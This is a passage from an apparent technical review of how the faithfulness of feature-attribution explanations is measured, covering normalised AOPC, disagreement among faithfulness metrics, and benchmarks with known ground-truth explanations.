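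Here $N$ is the number of features, $r$ is the order of removal, and $x_{\setminus r_{1:i}}$ is the input without the first $i$ features in that order. Comprehensiveness is the AOPC when the most important features are removed first, so higher is better. Sufficiency is the AOPC when the least important features are removed first, so lower is better. Both use the removal orders from earlier sections but measure the fall in output instead of the output itself.

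Edin and colleagues compare two linear models on an input whose four features all equal 1. The first model has weights (0.2, 0.3, 0.1, 0.4) and the second has weights (0, 0.1, 0.7, 0.2). Both output 1.0, and each model's weights are the correct attribution.

| Model | Removed first | Total fall after each removal | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Most important | 0.4, 0.7, 0.9, 1.0 | 0.75 |
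| First | Least important | 0.1, 0.3, 0.6, 1.0 | 0.50 |
| Second | Most important | 0.7, 0.9, 1.0, 1.0 | 0.90 |
| Second | Least important | 0, 0.1, 0.3, 1.0 | 0.35 |

The second model scores better on both comprehensiveness (0.90 against 0.75) and sufficiency (0.35 against 0.50) only because most of its output comes from one feature. Relying on few features may be good for a model, but Edin and colleagues argue that researchers should measure it separately.

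The score also depends on how the model combines features. Their OR model adds 0.7 if $x_1$ or $x_2$ is present and 0.3 if $x_3$ or $x_4$ is. Removing $x_1$ alone changes nothing, so even the best ranking gives cumulative falls of 0, 0.7, 0.7 and 1.0, which average 0.60. Their AND model adds each amount only if both features in the pair are present. Removing $x_1$ lowers the output by 0.7 and then removing $x_3$ lowers it by the remaining 0.3, so the cumulative falls are 0.7, 1.0, 1.0 and 1.0, which average 0.925.

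Edin and colleagues give the lowest and highest AOPC for each model. The average over random orders is easy to add:

| Model | Lowest AOPC | Random order | Highest AOPC |
|---|---|---|---|
| First linear | 0.500 | 0.625 | 0.750 |
| Second linear | 0.350 | 0.625 | 0.900 |
| OR | 0.325 | 0.417 | 0.600 |
| AND | 0.650 | 0.833 | 0.925 |

A random ranking of the AND model's features gets a better comprehensiveness score, on average, than the best possible ranking for the OR model. *Stability Bands for Feature Attribution* (2026) reports similar results for real models. Random rankings averaged 0.666 on a model that predicts the logarithm of a price, while the best method scored 0.412 on a model that predicts retail orders. The outputs are in different units, which alone would make the scores incomparable.

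### Putting every model on the same scale

Carton, Rathore and Tan (2020) proposed an earlier correction in *Evaluating and Characterizing Human Rationales*. One of their classifiers, which detected personal attacks in Wikipedia comments, predicted "no attack" when given an empty text, so highlighting no words at all counted as a perfectly sufficient explanation of that prediction. They rescaled the scores by how much the output falls when the whole text is removed, which deals with this problem and with differences in units. However, the two linear models' scores stay at 0.75 and 0.90 after rescaling, because removing everything lowers both outputs by 1.

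Edin and colleagues instead find the lowest and highest AOPC that any order could give for that model and that input, and rescale the score to lie between them:

$$\mathrm{NAOPC}=\frac{\mathrm{AOPC}-\mathrm{AOPC}_{\mathrm{low}}}{\mathrm{AOPC}_{\mathrm{high}}-\mathrm{AOPC}_{\mathrm{low}}}.$$

(This follows the paper's algorithm. The printed formula subtracts the upper limit in the numerator, which is presumably a misprint because it would put every score between −1 and 0.) Both linear models now get a comprehensiveness of 1 and a sufficiency of 0, the best possible values.

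The limits are hard to find. Edin and colleagues' exact version tries every order, and 12 words have 479 million possible orders. Their faster version runs the beam search that Zhou and Shah had used to build explanations, once for the highest score and once for the lowest. If the search keeps $B$ partial orders at each step, a text of $N$ words needs about $BN^2$ runs of the model, compared with $N$ for plain AOPC. For 100 words and $B=5$, that is 50,000 runs instead of 100. The 50,000 runs took about a minute with BERT, a fairly small language model, on one A100 processor. Texts of 512 tokens (words or pieces of words) took about ten minutes each.

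The search needed to keep only five partial orders for most datasets, but 1,000 for news articles. Edin and colleagues suspect that a narrow search discards the right order too early because some words in these articles matter only in combination. If the search misses the best order, its estimate of the upper limit is too low.

The exact search could take much less computation than they suggest. The model's output depends on which words are missing, not the order of their removal, so a 12-word text has only 4,096 versions to run. The best and worst orders can then be computed from those outputs. A 20-word text would need about a million runs, roughly as many as the beam search uses on 512 tokens. Half of the SST-2 and SNLI texts in their main experiments were about that length or shorter.

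### How much the rankings changed

Edin and colleagues tested twelve public language models built on BERT, DistilBERT, RoBERTa or GPT-2. Each had been fine-tuned on one of five datasets: Yelp (business reviews), IMDB and SST-2 (film reviews), AG-News (news topics) and SNLI (whether one sentence follows from another). They used eight explanation methods on 1,000 texts from each dataset, except SST-2, where they used 400.

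The highest achievable score differed widely between models. On very short Yelp reviews, it was around 0.3 for a RoBERTa model fine-tuned on IMDB and around 0.8 for a BERT model fine-tuned on Yelp. A score of 0.25 would be close to the best possible for the first model but poor for the second.

To see whether this mattered, they used Kendall's rank correlation to compare the rankings before and after normalisation. The correlation is 1 if no pair changes order and 0 if half of the pairs do.

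| Dataset | Models, comprehensiveness | Models, sufficiency | Methods, comprehensiveness | Methods, sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp | 0.87 | 0.47 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| SST-2 | 0.89 | 0.43 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| IMDB | 0.93 | 0.72 | 0.99 | 0.97 |
| SNLI | 0.71 | 1.00 | 0.81 | 0.86 |
| AG-News | 0.25 | 0.67 | 0.90 | 0.83 |

On the three review datasets, more than 90% of model pairs kept their order on comprehensiveness. On sufficiency, over a quarter of the pairs swapped order on Yelp and SST-2. For comprehensiveness on longer reviews, the effect is smaller than the paper suggests when it describes the change as radical.

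The table's SNLI and AG-News rows need some caution because their labels may be swapped. A swap would explain why the table reports no change in the models' sufficiency ranking on SNLI, while the paper's chart of the same scores shows two models trading places under attention, integrated gradients and LIME. The chart's largest reversal is in comprehensiveness on SNLI with integrated gradients. Three models scored 0.32, 0.55 and 0.56 before normalisation and 0.71, 0.66 and 0.62 after it, so their ranking reversed completely and the worst model became the best.

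Normalisation barely changed the rankings of methods within one model. For a single text, it shifts and rescales every method's score in the same way, so their order stays the same. The order can change only when the tester averages scores over texts with different limits. Edin and colleagues therefore say that normalisation is unnecessary for ranking methods on one model, though they tested too few models and tasks to rule out exceptions.

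Large differences between models remained after normalisation. DecompX, a method designed for transformers, had a comprehensiveness of 0.75 on Yelp for a BERT model and 0.44 for a RoBERTa model, both fine-tuned on IMDB. Edin and colleagues suggest, without having tested it, that the RoBERTa model violates assumptions that most explanation methods share, such as the independence of each word's contribution.

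### The eleven studies

Edin and colleagues list eleven published studies that compared AOPC across models, and say the studies' findings may be misleading. Five proposed training strategies, two trained models to explain themselves, one proposed a new architecture, and three analysed explanation methods in different settings. Edin and colleagues did not rerun any of the studies, so nobody knows how many conclusions would change. The objection affects the three studies below to different degrees.

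Li and colleagues' result is clearly vulnerable to this problem. They normalised by the score for an empty input, as Carton and colleagues proposed, and included random rankings, whose comprehensiveness was similar for the ordinary classifier (0.19) and the new one (0.22). Similar random scores don't rule this problem out, because the two linear models have identical random scores but upper limits of 0.75 and 0.90. Li and colleagues' training encourages the classifier to ignore low-ranked words. If it now relies on fewer words, its score could rise without any improvement in the explanations. Computing the upper limits for both classifiers would show how much of the gain comes from this change.

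In *Discriminative Feature Attributions*, Bhalla, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2023) changed image classifiers so that erasing the unimportant parts of a picture would not affect the output. Their training method searches for the smallest part of each image that preserves the output, so it too could favour models that rely on fewer features. However, they also tested their explanations on partly artificial images for which they roughly knew the right answer, and the objection to AOPC does not affect that evidence.

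The charge seems least fair to Chrysostomou and Aletras (2022), in *An Empirical Study on Explanations in Out-of-Domain Settings*. Much of their study compares one model's scores on familiar and unfamiliar text, and they warned that the results were misleading. For a classifier trained on Yelp, DeepLIFT's comprehensiveness was 0.16 on Yelp, 0.21 on SST and 0.23 on IMDB, so its explanations appeared more faithful on unfamiliar text. But random rankings scored 0.12, 0.17 and 0.19, so DeepLIFT beat them by 0.04 on all three datasets. They recommended always reporting a random baseline.

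Some researchers still compare faithfulness scores across models without accounting for each model's limits. In *Don't Go Breaking My LLM*, Tropeano, Maistro and colleagues (2026) removed up to 16 attention layers from five language models and found that faithfulness often got worse, sometimes while accuracy held steady. Their definitions of comprehensiveness and sufficiency include no such limits, although Maria Maistro and Tuukka Ruotsalo worked on both this paper and *Normalized AOPC*. Removing layers can change a model's confidence and the way it combines words, and either change could shift the scores. The finding may well be right, but these scores cannot distinguish worse explanations from a change in scale.

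### What a normalised score leaves open

Normalisation gives all models the same worst and best scores, but the score for a random ranking still varies between models. A random ranking gets a normalised comprehensiveness of 0.50 on either linear model, 0.33 on the OR model and 0.67 on the AND model, so a score of 0.5 is better than chance on the OR model and worse than chance on the AND model. Subtracting normalised sufficiency from normalised comprehensiveness would bring random rankings to zero on every model, as SRG does. But the best possible difference would then be 1 for the linear models and only 0.73 for the OR and AND models, because those two, like the dog detector, have no ranking that is best on both measures.

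*ICE* (Basu and Chakraborty, 2026) compares explanations against a chance level that is the same for every model. It keeps the 20% of words that an explanation ranks highest, removes the rest, and measures how much of the prediction remains. It then does the same with 50 random sets of words and reports how often the explanation's words preserve more of the prediction than a random set does. A random explanation should beat a random set about half the time. In 18 of the 56 English tests that used deletion, the explanations beat the random sets less than half the time, which raw scores would not have shown.

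Even so, the result depends on the imputer, as Picard and colleagues found for images. For Llama 3.2 on a version of SNLI, attention won 86.4% of the time when Basu and Chakraborty deleted words and 42.6% when they replaced them with words from other texts. For Qwen 2.5 on the same task, attention won 77.3% of the time with deletion and 77.5% with replacement.

NAOPC has the same weakness, because its limits come from the same altered inputs. Edin and colleagues normally replaced words with a mask token, a placeholder that BERT-style models meet in training. GPT-2 has no mask token, so they used its end-of-text marker, which may disrupt the model wherever it appears. On GPT-2, integrated gradients scored 0.62 for comprehensiveness and 0.63 for sufficiency after normalisation, so removing the supposedly important words first was no more damaging than removing them last. The comprehensiveness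 score alone would make the explanation look reasonably good.

There is a deeper problem with using the best achievable order as the standard. In the OR model, $x_1$ and $x_2$ have identical roles and matter more than $x_3$ and $x_4$, so a sensible ranking puts them together at the top. That ranking gets a perfect normalised comprehensiveness of 1, but its normalised sufficiency is 0.27 instead of 0. To get 0, a ranking has to place a feature from the weaker pair between $x_1$ and $x_2$. The ranking $x_2, x_4, x_3, x_1$ does so, and has the best possible sufficiency and the worst possible comprehensiveness at the same time. (*Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* treats such conflicts between measures formally.)

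Computing the upper limit also produces the explanation that reaches it, but Zhou and Shah's planted-word tests showed that this explanation is not necessarily the most accurate. A normalised score of 0.75 therefore means only that an explanation's removal score is three-quarters of the way from the worst to the best. Connecting that score to what the model relied on requires separate evidence.

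## When twenty measures judge the same explanations

Other measures could supply some of that evidence. If measures built on different formulas rank the same explanations in the same order, that is a reason to trust the order, although the measures could all share a bias. The comparisons so far have mostly kept one measure and changed the filler, the network or the dataset, but several teams have kept the explanations fixed and changed the measure.

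### Images as examiners

Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues (2019), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics*, borrowed their approach from psychological testing, where consistency is usually called reliability. They could check a measure's reliability even though they had no correct explanations against which to check its validity.

They trained one small network on CIFAR-10 and explained its output for all 10,000 test images with saliency, gradient times input, DeepSHAP and deep Taylor decomposition (a relative of LRP). They added an edge detector as a control, since it has no access to the network. They scored the heatmaps with AOPC in both removal orders and with a form of faithfulness correlation that removes one pixel at a time. For each measure, they tried replacing the removed pixels with the mean colour and with random colours.

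To find out whether a measure ranks the methods the same way on every image, they treated the images as examiners who each rank the same candidates. Psychologists call agreement between examiners inter-rater reliability and often measure it with Krippendorff's alpha:

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}.$$

$D_o$ is the observed disagreement and $D_e$ the disagreement expected by chance. Alpha is 1 if every image gives the same ranking, about 0 if the rankings are no more alike than random ones, and negative if they disagree systematically.

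Suppose two images rank three methods in the order A, B, C, and a third image ranks them A, C, B. Disagreement is the squared difference between the ranks that two images give a method. A is always first, so its three pairs of ranks add nothing. B has ranks 2, 2 and 3, and C has ranks 3, 3 and 2, so each has two pairs that differ by one. The average disagreement over all nine pairs is 4/9, or 0.44. Pairing all nine ranks regardless of method gives the chance level, an average of 1.5. Alpha is therefore 1 − 0.44/1.5 = 0.70. If the third image had reversed the order to C, B, A, alpha would be −0.19.

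The highest alpha Tomsett and colleagues found was 0.48, for AOPC with the most important pixels removed first and replaced with the mean colour. Researchers often regard an alpha below 0.65 as unreliable. Without the edge detector, alpha for AOPC fell to 0.37, and it fell to 0.13 when random colours also replaced the mean colour. The one-pixel measure's alpha never exceeded 0.18.

With this many images, alpha is nearly equal to the average rank correlation between two images. A value of 0.13 therefore means that the ranking on one image poorly predicts the ranking on another. An average over many images can still be reliable. The Spearman–Brown formula from test theory predicts that average rankings from two separate samples of 100 images would correlate at about 0.94. The low alphas are a bigger problem for judging a single heatmap than for reading an average over a large test set. A low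 alpha might even be correct, because if one method explains some images better and another explains others better, a perfect measure would rank them differently from image to image.

The disagreement between measures is harder to dismiss. When the most important pixels were replaced first, gradient times input or DeepSHAP did best, depending on what replaced them. When the least important were replaced first, the edge detector and deep Taylor decomposition did best and gradient times input came last. The edge detector did well because it gives low values to large areas of even colour, and replacing those areas with the mean colour removes little that the network uses.

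Tomsett and colleagues also correlated the measures across images, one explanation method at a time. DeepSHAP's AOPC scores in the two removal orders correlated at 0.77. A high AOPC is good in one order and bad in the other, so unless the team had reversed one of the scales, DeepSHAP tended to do badly in one order on the images where it did well in the other. The likely reason is that the network's output collapses easily on some images, whatever the tester removes. Pictures of frogs, for instance, scored better than other classes in one order and worse in the other. Symmetric relevance gain, which Blücher and colleagues proposed later, cancels this kind of effect.

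The team presents these results as an illustration from one network, not a general finding. Fresz, Loercher and Huber (2024), in *Classification Metrics for Image Explanations*, found higher reliability with a measure that removes nothing from the image. They arranged four photographs in a mosaic, two of them from the class to be explained, and computed the share of positive attribution that fell on those two. Alpha was 0.71 on ImageNet mosaics with a ResNet50, but stayed below 0.6 on every dataset with a VGG-11.

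The alpha of 0.71 is not directly comparable with the 0.48, because alpha depends on which methods are ranked, as the effect of the edge detector shows. The higher alpha also does not make the mosaic measure more valid. Fresz and colleagues point out that an explanation highlighting a single pixel in the right photograph would get a perfect score on that measure.

*Enhancing Post-Hoc Explanation Benchmark Reliability for Image Classification* (2023) tries to raise alpha by changing the classifier instead of the measure. Like ROAR, it trains the classifier on altered images, but it then explains and tests that same classifier. This doesn't help someone who has to explain a classifier already in use, because retraining would change it.

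### Seventeen methods on photographs, scans and point clouds

The largest comparison of measures is LATEC, a benchmark from *Navigating the Maze of Explainable AI* (Klein, Lüth and colleagues, 2024) that covers 17 explanation methods and 20 measures. Eleven of the measures are meant to capture faithfulness, six test robustness (whether the explanation stays the same when the input changes slightly), and three test complexity (whether the explanation is concise).

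The team used three kinds of data: ordinary images, three-dimensional medical volumes, and point clouds, which represent an object's surface as a set of points in space. For each kind, the team used three datasets and three network architectures, one of them a transformer. Some methods work only on transformers and some do not work on point clouds, which leaves 7,560 combinations of method, measure, dataset and network. The team published 378,000 scores, or 50 per combination.

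The table shows how seven of the faithfulness measures ranked three of the methods on images, where 1 is the best rank and 17 the worst.

| Measure | Occlusion | Kernel SHAP | DeepSHAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness correlation | 2 | 13 | 5 |
| Region perturbation | 3 | 17 | 4 |
| ROAD | 8 | 11 | 9 |
| Insertion | 12 | 16 | 2 |
| Infidelity | 14 | 17 | 12 |
| Deletion | 15 | 16 | 3 |
| Pixel flipping | 16 | 15 | 5 |

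A researcher could cite a well-known measure to call occlusion either one of the best methods or one of the worst. Occlusion ranks third under region perturbation and sixteenth under pixel flipping, although the two measures are similar and both remove the most important parts first. One possible reason is that occlusion produces blocky heatmaps, which suit a test that removes whole regions.

Klein and colleagues tested whether measures agree by comparing the ranks they gave each method with random ranks. Random ranks from 1 to 17 would have a standard deviation of 4.9. Across all eleven faithfulness measures, including the four not shown above, the standard deviation is 5.1 for occlusion and 2.7 for Kernel SHAP. The measures agree fairly well that Kernel SHAP is poor on images, but their ranks for occlusion are as scattered as random ones.

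The team checked this with Levene's test, which compares how spread out two sets of numbers are. For each method, network and dataset, they tested whether the ranks from a group of measures were significantly less spread out than random ranks. On images, the ranks were significantly less spread out than random in only about 27% of cases for occlusion, gradient times input, DeepLIFT and ScoreCAM (a variant of Grad-CAM). The same was true in a large majority of cases for Kernel SHAP, DeepSHAP and Expected Gradients, which averages integrated gradients over many reference inputs.

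The 27% is a weighted average over the faithfulness, robustness and complexity measures, so it doesn't describe faithfulness alone. The team used a significance level of 0.1, so purely random ranks would pass about 10% of the time. A failed test doesn't show that the ranks are random, because a handful of ranks is too few to detect moderate agreement. Near-ties can also inflate the spread of ranks.

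For images, the average spread between measures was about the same for each network and each dataset, so a researcher could not have avoided the disagreement by choosing a different network or dataset.

### Averaging measures that disagree

Klein and colleagues respond with a scheme that they call aggregate-then-rank:

1. For each measure, take a method's median standardised score on every pairing of a dataset and a network.
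2. Average those medians within one kind of data.
3. Rank the methods separately under each measure.
4. Report the mean and median of each method's ranks, along with their standard deviation.

Ranking before combining the measures is sensible because their raw scores have different units. An average of a correlation and a squared error would depend mostly on whichever produced larger numbers. The standard deviation is the most useful part of the scheme because it separates a method that ranks in the middle on every measure from one that ranks first on half of them and last on the other half. Like averaging over settings, using many measures makes cherry-picking harder.

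By this scheme, Expected Gradients was consistently among the best methods for faithfulness and robustness, and the team recommends trying it first. They also found that rankings mostly carried over between networks and datasets of the same kind, whereas Meta-Rank's rankings usually did not. But rankings changed a lot between kinds of data. LIME, for instance, did badly on images but well on point clouds.

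An average depends on which measures are included, though, because each counts equally, even near-duplicates. In the published ranks for medical volumes, faithfulness correlation, faithfulness estimate and monotonicity correlation produce identical rankings of all 17 methods. On images, the same three measures rank occlusion second, third and fourteenth, so they are not interchangeable. Perfect agreement over 17 methods is very unlikely to be a coincidence. Tied or invalid scores, or a mistake in the table, seem more plausible.

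Whatever the cause, the three identical columns change which method ranks higher. LRP Attention, which combines LRP with a transformer's attention weights, has a mean faithfulness rank of 6.2 on volumes, ahead of Expected Gradients with 7.0. If the identical ranks count once instead of three times, Expected Gradients leads with 6.1, and LRP Attention has 7.3.

A more basic problem is that the eleven measures may not measure the same thing. Averaging reduces noise if they do, but otherwise the average rank depends on how many measures of each kind the team happened to include. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* argues that measures in this field disagree mostly because they are based on different specifications of what faithfulness requires. LATEC's standard deviations show where the measures disagree, but not whether the disagreement comes from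 noise or from measuring different things.

### Looking for duplicates

If two measures always agreed, one would be redundant, and dropping it would make an average fairer. Stassin, Englebert and colleagues (2023) searched for such pairs among 14 measures in *An Experimental Investigation into the Evaluation of Explainability Methods*. They applied nine explanation methods to 2,000 images from ImageNet, using two networks, and 2,000 from CIFAR-10, using one. They also scored three dummy heatmaps: random values, an edge detector's output, and a smooth blob in the centre of the picture.

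They found near-duplicates only among the complexity and robustness measures. None of the 15 pairs of faithfulness measures correlated significantly in all three settings. This criterion is strict, because a correlation over only 12 heatmaps has to be high to be significant, especially after the team's correction for testing many pairs. Some pairs did agree in some settings. Faithfulness correlation and faithfulness estimate, which both compare attributions with drops in output, had rank correlations of 0.82 and 0.73 on the two ImageNet networks. According to a later paper by other researchers, Gevaert and colleagues also found low correlations between faithfulness measures.

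The three dummy heatmaps provide a rough check on validity, since none of them uses the network. No faithfulness measure consistently ranked all three near the bottom. Pixel flipping ranked the random heatmap well on ResNet-50, and one measure ranked the central blob best on one dataset and worst on another. A good ranking for the random heatmap is stronger evidence against a measure, because photographers tend to put their subject in the middle, so a central blob may mark roughly what the network used, while random values can do so only by luck.

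Barr, Fatsi and colleagues (2023), in *The Disagreement Problem in Faithfulness Metrics*, ran a similar comparison on tables, using one artificial dataset and four public ones. They compared three measures:

- PGI, which slightly changes the top $k$ features and records how far the output moves;
- ablation, which disturbs features in order of importance and tracks the model's performance;
- bottleneck distance, which compares the overall shape of one method's explanations with the shape of every other method's, without changing any inputs.

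Barr and colleagues' results suggest a narrower conclusion than the one they draw, which is that the measures show little consensus. PGI and ablation ranked the same three explanations best, in the same order, on all five datasets. Only bottleneck distance gave different results, and it scores explanations highest when they are most typical of the group. Barr and colleagues acknowledge that it contains no notion of a good explanation, so its disagreement with the other two is not very surprising.

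PGI and ablation both work by disturbing inputs, so their agreement doesn't prove that either is right. A separate experiment tested PGI, ablation and bottleneck distance on explanations whose order from best to worst was known. The team took exact explanations of a logistic regression and shuffled a growing share of them between rows of the table, so that they matched their inputs less and less well. Only ablation's scores got steadily worse, as they should. Bottleneck distance did not change until the team had shuffled more than half of the rows, and PGI did not follow the order at all.

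PGI also depends heavily on $k$. On a dataset of spam emails with 57 features, the team compared integrated gradients computed with several reference inputs. One reference input ranked first for $k$ up to 11, another from 12 to 41, and a third above that. Nothing in the theory determines which $k$ to use.

Recent work on language models has found similar conflicts between measures of explanations written in words. *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?* (2026) applied two pass-or-fail measures of faithfulness to explanations of answers to ECQA, a set of common-sense questions. Averaged over four models, the measures gave opposite results on 48.3% of the explanations, close to the 50% expected from two unrelated tests that each pass half of the explanations.

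### Disturbing the input to test the measure

When measures disagree and the right answer is unknown, researchers can still check whether a measure behaves sensibly. Hedström, Bommer and colleagues (2023), in *The Meta-Evaluation Problem in Explainable AI*, built a tool called MetaQuantus for this. It assumes that a good measure should react to disturbances that matter and ignore the rest.

A minor disturbance leaves the network's predicted class unchanged, and a disruptive one changes it. The tester can disturb the image by adding a little noise or a lot, or disturb the network by multiplying its weights by random numbers, either all very close to 1 or widely scattered. In each case the tester explains the disturbed case afresh, scores the new explanation, and compares the result with the original score. Four quantities, each between 0 and 1, go into the final result. The table shows them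 for noise added to ImageNet images, next to a fake measure that gives the same scores whatever happens. (The values for the fake measure come from a separate check.)

| What the tester wants | Fake measure | Faithfulness correlation | Pixel flipping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minor noise leaves scores alone | 1.00 | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| Minor noise leaves the ranking of methods alone | 1.00 | 0.34 | 0.71 |
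| Disruptive noise changes scores | 0.00 | 0.55 | 0.69 |
| Disruptive noise makes scores worse | 0.00 | 0.47 | 0.57 |
| Average | 0.50 | 0.47 | 0.62 |

Averaged over the disturbances to images and to weights, faithfulness correlation scored 0.48 on ImageNet and pixel flipping scored 0.70. Faithfulness correlation therefore did no better than a measure that ignores the explanation. Its weakest result came from adding invisible noise to the image. The ImageNet test ranked three explanation methods, so a random ranking would put a method in its original place one time in three. With the noise added, faithfulness correlation did so 34% of the time, which is about the same as chance.

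The final score runs from 0 to 1, but even a good measure is unlikely to reach 1. The first row is an average p-value from a test of whether the scores before and after the disturbance differ. When there is no systematic difference, p-values average about 0.5, so a measure whose scores change only at random gets about 0.5 in that row. Only scores that don't change at all would get 1. A good measure could realistically reach about 0.88 overall, so the fact that none reached 1 is not in itself a sign of failure.

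The reaction tests depend on a more doubtful assumption. When the tester scrambles the network's weights, a measure passes only if its scores get worse. But an explanation of a scrambled network can be perfectly faithful to that network. In the toy model with features $A$ to $D$, gradient times input gives each feature's exact contribution whatever the weights are. The form of infidelity that only records which features the tester removed would therefore give it a perfect score of 0 both before and after the scrambling. MetaQuantus would count this correct result as a failure to react.

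Failing the test for minor disturbances is therefore stronger evidence against a measure than failing the test for disruptive ones. If invisible noise changes a measure's rankings, the measure cannot support a claim that one method is better than another on a given image. Passing both tests shows that a measure is steady and responds to something, but not that it responds to faithfulness. Hedström and colleagues warn against inferring validity from the scores. They also tried twelve combinations of filler and group size for faithfulness correlation and got similar results. Since fillers can reverse a ranking, a test that rates them about equally does little to help choose the right one.

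Validity needs a different kind of test. *A Comparative Study of Faithfulness Metrics for Model Interpretability Methods* (2022) defines the diagnosticity of a measure $F$ as

$$D(F) = P(u \succ_F v \mid u \succ v),$$

the probability that $F$ prefers explanation $u$ to explanation $v$ when $u$ really is more faithful. A measure that guesses would score 0.5. Diagnosticity asks directly whether a measure is right, whereas alpha and the two disturbance tests only ask whether it is steady or responsive. To compute it, however, a researcher needs pairs of explanations with a known winner, which usually means building a model or dataset for which the correct explanation is known in advance.

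## Benchmarks built so that the right explanation is known

Researchers have three main ways to produce a correct explanation. They can use a model simple enough to read, such as a decision tree. They can design data in which only certain features predict the answer, train a network on them, and treat those features as the explanation. Or they can build images from separate parts, remove a part, and record how far the model's output falls.

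*Exploring SAIG Methods for an Objective Evaluation of XAI* (Miró-Nicolau, Moyà-Alcover and Arias-Duart, 2026) reviews sixteen image benchmarks with known correct explanations and finds that most of the papers introducing them do not analyse earlier benchmarks. Baer (2026) reports in *xaitimesynth* that time-series researchers similarly write a new data generator from scratch for each study, and offers a shared one.

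### What the data contain and what the model uses

Designing the data does not determine which features a trained model will use. Suppose every picture in a dataset contains two lamps, one in the centre and one at the edge, and both are on in class 1 and off in class 0. The designer marks both lamps as the ground truth because each one identifies the class. But a network could classify every picture correctly using either lamp or both, so it might use only the edge lamp.

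| Explanation | Correct for this network? | Share of the attribution on marked lamps | Share of marked lamps highlighted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edge lamp only | Yes | 100% | 50% |
| Centre lamp only | No | 100% | 50% |
| Both lamps equally | No | 100% | 100% |

The first score cannot separate the three explanations, and the second prefers a wrong one.

This happens with real networks. In *AttributionLab* (2023), Zhang, Li and colleagues designed pictures in which objects in the centre and at the edge both counted as ground truth. Their network reached 100% accuracy on the training data while ignoring the objects in the centre. *The Blame Problem in Evaluating Local Explanations, and How to Tackle it* (2023) shows a similar mismatch between the importance scores built into a dataset and the decisions of a small network trained on it.

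Some benchmarks still rely on the assumption that the network uses the features their designers intended. *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (2026) warns that ground truth is ill-defined for real photographs, since a bird classifier may use the trees behind the bird. It then places geometric shapes on backgrounds from the *Where's Waldo?* books and assumes that the network uses the shapes. That is reasonable as long as the backgrounds give no clue to the class. But as Zhang and colleagues point out, a network might recognise a square by its corners alone, and then a heatmap highlighting the whole square would be wrong.

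One benchmark makes the right explanation known by setting the network's weights by hand. Its main network counts the pixels of several colours and reports the most common colour, so every pixel in the coloured patches matters equally. DeepSHAP highlighted the right pixels but gave some positive values and others negative ones, even when they were neighbours of similar colour. But a hand-built network may not resemble a trained one. Each colour detector in this network responds fully to one exact shade and not at all to the next. That response is probably much more abrupt than training would produce, and hard for gradient methods to handle.

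### Questions about spheres, and birds with missing beaks

CLEVR-XAI is an early benchmark that uses designed data. In *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI*, Arras, Osman and Samek (2020) trained a network to answer questions about computer-rendered scenes of spheres, cubes and cylinders on a grey surface. For a question such as "What material is the tiny cyan sphere?", the ground truth is the sphere's pixels. Because the question selects the object, a method can't succeed by highlighting whatever stands out.

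The network answered 98.2% of the 39,761 simple questions correctly. The team compared ten explanation methods by the share of each heatmap's total that fell on the right object. LRP, which Samek had helped develop, scored highest, at 0.85. Integrated gradients scored 0.71 and guided backpropagation 0.58. These are best-case results, because the team chose each method's settings on the benchmark itself.

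Arras and colleagues also tested their assumption that the network relies on the object to answer the question. An object's colour can only be seen on the object itself, so they repeated the comparison with colour questions alone. The top three scores rose by at most 0.02, which suggests that the network relies on the object for other questions too. The check is somewhat circular because it uses the explanation methods that the benchmark is supposed to judge.

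The simple scenes also affect the scores. Integrated gradients scored 0.71 with a grey reference image but 0.27 with a black one. The method multiplies by each pixel's distance from the reference, so a grey reference gives the grey background almost no credit, however the network uses it. Natural photographs rarely have a background of one colour, so this advantage would disappear. The ranking of methods also depends on object size. Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies Grad-CAM by guided backpropagation, scored lower than integrated gradients over all correctly answered questions (0.58 against 0.71) but higher when the object was large (0.83 against 0.80).

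For harder questions, the team could not settle on one ground truth. If a question compares other objects with a small brown sphere, the relevant objects could be the sphere alone, the sphere and the other small objects, or all of those plus every shiny object. The benchmark includes all three versions.

Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2023), in *FunnyBirds*, measure importance on the trained network instead of inferring it from the data. They invented 50 species of cartoon bird, each with its own combination of beak, eyes, feet, tail and wings. They measure how much the beak matters by rendering the same bird without it and recording the change in the network's output. The training images include birds with missing parts, so a beakless bird is not out of distribution.

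They tested 24 combinations of network and explanation method. All had trouble estimating how much each part mattered, and the ranking of the methods changed between networks. They had also tried real backgrounds and textured parts, which barely changed the results because the networks learned to ignore the extra detail. This makes the cartoon style less of a concern, but it does not show that the results carry over to photographs with informative backgrounds.

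Removing one part at a time is also only one way to define importance. The dog detector from the first section gives 6 of its 10 points when at least one ear is visible. Removing either ear alone doesn't change the score, so this definition gives both ears zero. Shapley values give each ear 3, so they would be marked down under this definition. This kind of overlap is likely in FunnyBirds, because its 50 species use so few of the 2,592 possible part combinations that two or three parts may be enough to identify a species. Hesse and colleagues acknowledge that their ground truth assumes a simplified model that handles each part separately, which the real network need not do.

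Correlated features cause similar problems in tabular data. *Synthetic Benchmarks for Scientific Research in Explainable Machine Learning* (2021) provides XAI-Bench, a set of artificial tables in which the tester sets the correlations and can compute exact Shapley values. Alkhonini and Fkih (2026) ran five explanation methods on it and found that correlation between features affected the quality of explanations more than the choice of method did. A ranking of methods from a benchmark with independent features may therefore be of little use for a table with correlated features, such as age and years of employment.

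### Four measures and a decision tree

Known explanations can test measures as well as methods. MetaQuantus checks only how a measure reacts to disturbances. *A comprehensive study on fidelity metrics for XAI* (Miró-Nicolau, Jaume-i-Capó and Moyà-Alcover, 2024) instead compared measures with explanations that the three researchers regarded as perfect. They trained decision trees on two sets of 52,000 small images of circles, squares and crosses, one set with black backgrounds and the other with textured ones. A tree reaches its output by checking one pixel after another, so the explanation consists of the pixels it checked. The weight of each pixel depends on impurity, roughly how well the check sorted the training images.

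The team scored these explanations with four common measures on 2,000 images from each set.

| Measure | Score expected for a perfect explanation | Black background | Textured background |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness correlation | 1 | 0.79 | 0.30 |
| Faithfulness estimate | 1 | 0.78 | 0.49 |
| Region perturbation | 1 | 0.22 | 0.23 |
| Infidelity | 0 | 5.99 | 86,300,000 |

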